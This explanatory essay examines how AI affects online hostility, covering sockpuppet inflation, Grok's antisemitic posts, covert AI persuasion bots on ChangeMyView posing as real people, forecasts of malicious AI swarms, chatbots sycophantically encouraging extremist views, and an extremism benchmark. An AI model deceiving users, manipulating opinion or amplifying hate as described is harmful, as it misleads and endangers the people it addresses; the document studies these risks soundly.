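Older automated accounts tended to post similar messages at similar times, which made them easier to spot. An LLM can word every message differently, so one person can pass for many. Suppose ten members of the invented town forum post in favour of closing the street and ten post against, and one opponent adds ten invented residents. The share of posters against closure rises from 50% to 67%, although no real person has changed their mind. Members who judge local opinion from the thread will think there is a two-to-one majority against closure, and an AI summary that reports percentages would repeat the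 error and make it look authoritative. Supporters may then stop posting, while opponents may become surer of their view because so many neighbours seem to agree with them.

Commercial chatbots refuse some hostile requests, but unevenly. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tested four consumer chatbots and found that about one in three attempts to get harmful content succeeded. Some chatbots resisted attacks that worked on others. One update to Google's Gemini left its overall failure rate about the same but made it more likely to produce some kinds of harmful content and less likely to produce others, so a chatbot that passes a test may fail it after an update.

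### Cases on record

The best-documented burst of AI-written hate came from xAI's own chatbot, Grok, which answers users in public on X. xAI updated Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend in 2025. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the new instructions told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The company said that day that it was removing the posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

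xAI later apologised and blamed a code change rather than the underlying model. According to JNS's *xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic, violent content*, the company said that for 16 hours the change had made Grok mirror extremist posts by X users instead of filtering them out. Czopek thinks that Grok's instructions and the material it draws on both probably played a part. These explanations are compatible, and in both of them some of the hatred began with people. Grok repeated it under the name of the site's own assistant, which may have made it look more acceptable than the same words from an anonymous account.

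US lawmakers noted in their *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025) that Grok had already engaged in Holocaust denial after an update on 14 May. xAI had blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised extra checks, less than two months before the July posts.

The University of Zurich's experiment on ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum, involved deception but little open hostility. In April 2025 the forum's moderators revealed that researchers had been posting AI-written comments for months without telling members. The bots posed as real people, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. Some tailored their arguments to guesses about a user's age, gender and politics. Users of the forum award a point to anyone who changes their mind, and the team's draft paper reported that the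 AI comments earned these points three to six times as often as human comments. The researchers decided not to publish the paper after members and Reddit protested.

The ChangeMyView case is one of the few with a measured effect on an audience. The bots argued against whatever view a user had posted, so they mostly moved people away from their starting position, which could bring opposing camps closer together rather than drive them apart, as is usually feared. But users post on ChangeMyView to be challenged, and the points they award for a changed view do not measure how they felt towards their opponents. The harm came when users learned of the deception. Some had confided in a program they took for a fellow victim, and any stranger's story on the forum then became easier to doubt.

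People have used AI-made pictures and videos in more openly hostile ways. In the summer of 2024, during the riots that followed a teenager's killing of three girls in Southport, England, people shared AI-made images of Muslim men with knives. In July 2025 the watchdog group Media Matters described racist videos on TikTok that appeared to come from Google's video generator Veo 3, some with millions of views. Around New Year 2026, X users had Grok edit photographs of women to undress them and post the results in public replies, until xAI restricted the feature.

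These cases differ in what AI contributed. The Southport riots began with a false claim that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker, which anyone could have typed without AI. The images added to existing anger. The altered photographs would once have taken skill and time to make, so AI allowed many more people to humiliate a particular woman. View counts for the TikTok videos measure how widely they were seen, but not whether viewers enjoyed them, reported them or scrolled past in disgust.

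### The forecast of AI swarms

The most discussed forecast is in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a 2026 *Science* article by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt as people react, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

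The article describes several ways swarms could affect online groups, depending on how platforms and governments respond. Swarms could fake agreement by posting the same opinion in many communities at once, so that it seems to have support across political divides. They could also keep groups apart by giving each community a different version of events. These tactics could have opposite effects on polarisation, because fake agreement might make opposing camps look closer than they are, while separate versions of events would give them less in common.

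Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to harass politicians, journalists and academics with abuse that looks spontaneous and adapts to the target's replies. The target may withdraw from public life before anyone establishes that the accounts are fake. The researchers also expect people to discredit real users by accusing them of being bots, which would add to the suspicion that already arises in small groups when members know that AI is available.

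The *Science* article argues that friendly swarms, one possible remedy, would be at a disadvantage because social media rewards outrage and honest campaigners cannot use deception. The argument about deception is strong, but the evidence on outrage is mixed. Posts about political opponents get shared more, but toxic comments do not get more likes.

In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues wrote that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations to come first, with people supplying local knowledge and judgement and AI supplying volume, translation and variation. Schroeder was also the lead author of the *Science* article, so this caution comes from someone who takes the threat seriously.

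Some researchers doubt that more propaganda would have much effect. In 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They pointed out that misleading content was already plentiful and easy to produce, and that most people see little of it because the demand comes mainly from a small group.

Evidence from the best-studied campaign before generative AI supports them. In the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and Gregory Eady and colleagues found no detectable effect on opinions, turnout or polarisation. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the operation relied on people, which limited its speed and its ability to learn from mistakes, and that it may also have aimed to spread distrust. Those limits are real, but the concentration of exposure also suggests that making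 text easier to produce does not by itself win an audience beyond people who already want the message. Swarms would have to reach others by joining their communities and earning trust there, and it is still unclear how well they could.

When a state-backed propaganda operation began using AI, it published more articles, and Wack and colleagues detected no loss of credibility in a survey experiment. But finding propaganda credible is very different from disliking the other side, and participants read the articles in a survey rather than during an argument.

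The effects could also differ by country. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues analyse the risks in Mali and Ethiopia, where armed conflict, restricted media and low or uneven trust in institutions already make online arguments dangerous. Only 36% of people in the region that the International Telecommunication Union classes as Africa used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, which limits how many people a swarm could reach directly. But those online include journalists, politicians and teachers, and radio programmes repeat what they post. An invented consensus could therefore reach people offline as if it were public opinion, without the clues that might have shown it was fake. The researchers did not observe such a case.

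### Chatbots and extremist grievances

A chatbot can also make someone more hostile in private, before they post anything. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, tested this for its *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026). Its researchers ran 180 tests on ten chatbots, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*. In a conversation about crime by migrants, Gab's chatbot Arya advised the user to buy guns and form a patrol of "trusted White men". In another, about feminism's supposed harm to men, the companion chatbot Nomi gave way over ten exchanges and finally said it would no longer defend feminism.

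These examples are striking, not typical. Avalle and colleagues also found high toxicity on Gab and other sites with little moderation. But the way the Nomi chatbot gradually gave in to the user resembles ordinary sycophancy. ISD points out that private, continuing conversations differ from social media, where the danger usually comes from seeing harmful posts or meeting harmful people. In a private chat, unlike in a forum, only the chatbot can object to an extreme remark.

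The Christchurch Call Foundation's Elevate benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI chatbots. The foundation supports an agreement between governments and technology companies that followed the murder of 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. The foundation's Mackenzie Rice said in an interview for *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) that most safety tests check whether a chatbot would help someone plan an attack, whereas Elevate tests how well chatbots respond earlier, while a person's motivation is still forming.

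Her team tested 11 chatbots on two kinds of conversation. In "exploration" scenarios, the user looks for information, and the chatbot should recognise when to refuse or give only a partial answer. In "expression" scenarios, the user airs a grievance, and the chatbot should respond without making the person's views more extreme. A chatbot fails a conversation if a majority of the judges fail it. The team did not require unanimity because people, including the foundation's own advisers and judges, disagree about when venting becomes dangerous.

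In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice describe what appears to be the same test. The researchers based the users' messages on public information about real extremists. A panel that included practitioners who help people leave violent movements checked the scenarios. A simulated user then talked with each chatbot over many exchanges, because safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

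The benchmark therefore measures what chatbots write to simulated users, not whether a real person would become more hateful, how often such conversations occur or what someone would post in a group afterwards. It also concerns violent extremism, so a chatbot could pass every scenario and still encourage the milder contempt found in most political threads. The experiments on agreeable chatbots are better evidence about that contempt because they tested real people.

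Models' willingness to argue for extreme causes when asked can change quickly. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models almost never agreed to persuade people on extreme topics such as radicalisation. Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any such request, without any tricks to get round its safeguards.

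Documented cases of radicalisation by chatbot are rare. Allen (2025), in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, counted one confirmed case, as of December 2025, in which a chatbot had helped someone radicalise themselves towards violence. The best-known example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 after a companion chatbot encouraged his plan to kill the Queen. More recent attacks raised a different issue, the use of chatbots for planning. The attacker in the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, allegedly used ChatGPT in this way. Such cases can be grave, but they are too rare to explain everyday hostility in online groups.

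### Quarrels about AI

AI itself now divides online groups. Some people defend it, others object to AI-made art or to companies' use of artists' work for training, and both sides use insults. These include "AI bros" for people who promote AI, "cogsuckers" for people attached to chatbots, and "clankers" for AI systems.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, dating from ChatGPT's release to June 2026. Fifteen of the communities opposed AI, four supported it, two hosted debate between the sides, and four were large general forums such as r/ChatGPT. The study analysed the roughly 336,000 posts that remained after it dropped deleted posts and those with almost no text.

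The team defined a toxic post as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably make a reader leave the discussion. Criticism of an AI system or company did not count unless it was rude or insulting. Three researchers labelled 766 posts by hand. The team then used GPT-5.4-mini, the LLM whose labels best matched theirs, to label the rest and to identify the main target of each toxic post.

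| Communities | Posts analysed | Share toxic | Main target of toxic posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting AI | 14,433 | 35.6% | People who oppose AI (67.2%) |
| Opposing AI | 41,447 | 29.1% | People who support AI (46.5%) |
| Debating AI | 8,896 | 24.7% | Both sides about equally (39.0% and 41.2%) |
| General AI forums | 270,869 | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

The gap between the first three groups and the general forums is large and remained after several checks. The gap between supporters and opponents of AI is much less certain. Toxicity varied widely between communities on each side, and the difference between the sides could easily be due to chance. r/DefendingAIArt supplied 94% of the posts in the supporting group, so the 35.6% figure mostly describes that one forum.

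The figures have other limits. On the hand-labelled posts, the model's false alarms outnumbered the toxic posts it missed, so it would overstate the number of toxic posts by about 8%. The team labelled only titles and the text of opening posts. This excluded replies, where much of the fighting probably happens, and images, which make up much of the content in communities that mock AI pictures. In r/FuckAI, for example, only 516 of 5,444 posts had enough text to analyse.

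Much of this conflict is between people. Members of the pro-AI forums mostly insulted opponents of AI, and members of the three largest anti-AI forums mostly insulted its supporters. In smaller communities such as r/clankers, the main target was the machines. Insulting a chatbot hurts nobody directly, whereas an artist who uses an AI tool can be hurt by reading insults to "AI enthusiasts".

The two sides also use the site's rules against each other. Members discussed reporting opponents to Reddit's administrators, coordinating votes and reposting AI-made videos to trigger copyright checks. Moderators of one anti-AI community banned supporters of AI, usually with automated bots. Such bans leave members of each side talking mostly to people who agree with them, a setting in which views tend to become more extreme. In that anti-AI community, people who posted about practical measures against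 AI, such as tools that protect images from use in training, were less likely than others to post toxic content.

The share of toxic posts in these communities rose from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024, then stayed about level even as the number of posts grew rapidly. When OpenAI released a new image generator in March 2025 and pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli spread widely, posts increased by 141% but the toxic share hardly changed. New members seem to have posted much as existing members did, which fits the finding that people adopt the tone they encounter. The study did not survey people's feelings, so it cannot show how much supporters and opponents of AI dislike each other outside these forums, most of which exist for arguing about AI.

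### How much deliberate misuse adds

People quarrelled on Usenet and over AI without the help of bots. They already produce so much hostility that AI would have to write far more than it does now to change the average much. Suppose 5% of human comments on a site are toxic and AI writes 2% of all comments, roughly the share of Reddit replies that Pangram flagged as AI-written in 2026. Even if half of the AI comments were abusive, the site's overall share would rise only from 5% to 5.9%. The abusive share of AI comments is probably much lower than half, because the AI comments that La Cava and colleagues examined on Reddit showed less conflict than human ones.

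If AI wrote 20% of comments and half of those were abusive, the same calculation would give a very different result, with 14% of all comments abusive. Detectors miss many short replies, and people who write abuse with AI have reason to hide it, so the 2% figure may be too low for the threads that matter most.

Averages also hide attacks on individuals. For example, a town councillor might get 30 messages a week, two of them abusive, on a forum with 10,000 comments. If one angry resident uses an LLM to send 60 more abusive messages under different names, the forum's share of toxic comments rises by about half a percentage point, but the share of abusive messages to the councillor rises from 7% to 69%. The councillor may resign, and other members may decide never to stand for office, without any visible change in the forum's average. Deliberate misuse therefore seems likely to do most of its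 harm to particular people before it changes the tone of whole communities. To catch it early, moderators would need to watch what individual members receive as well as how toxic the forum is overall.
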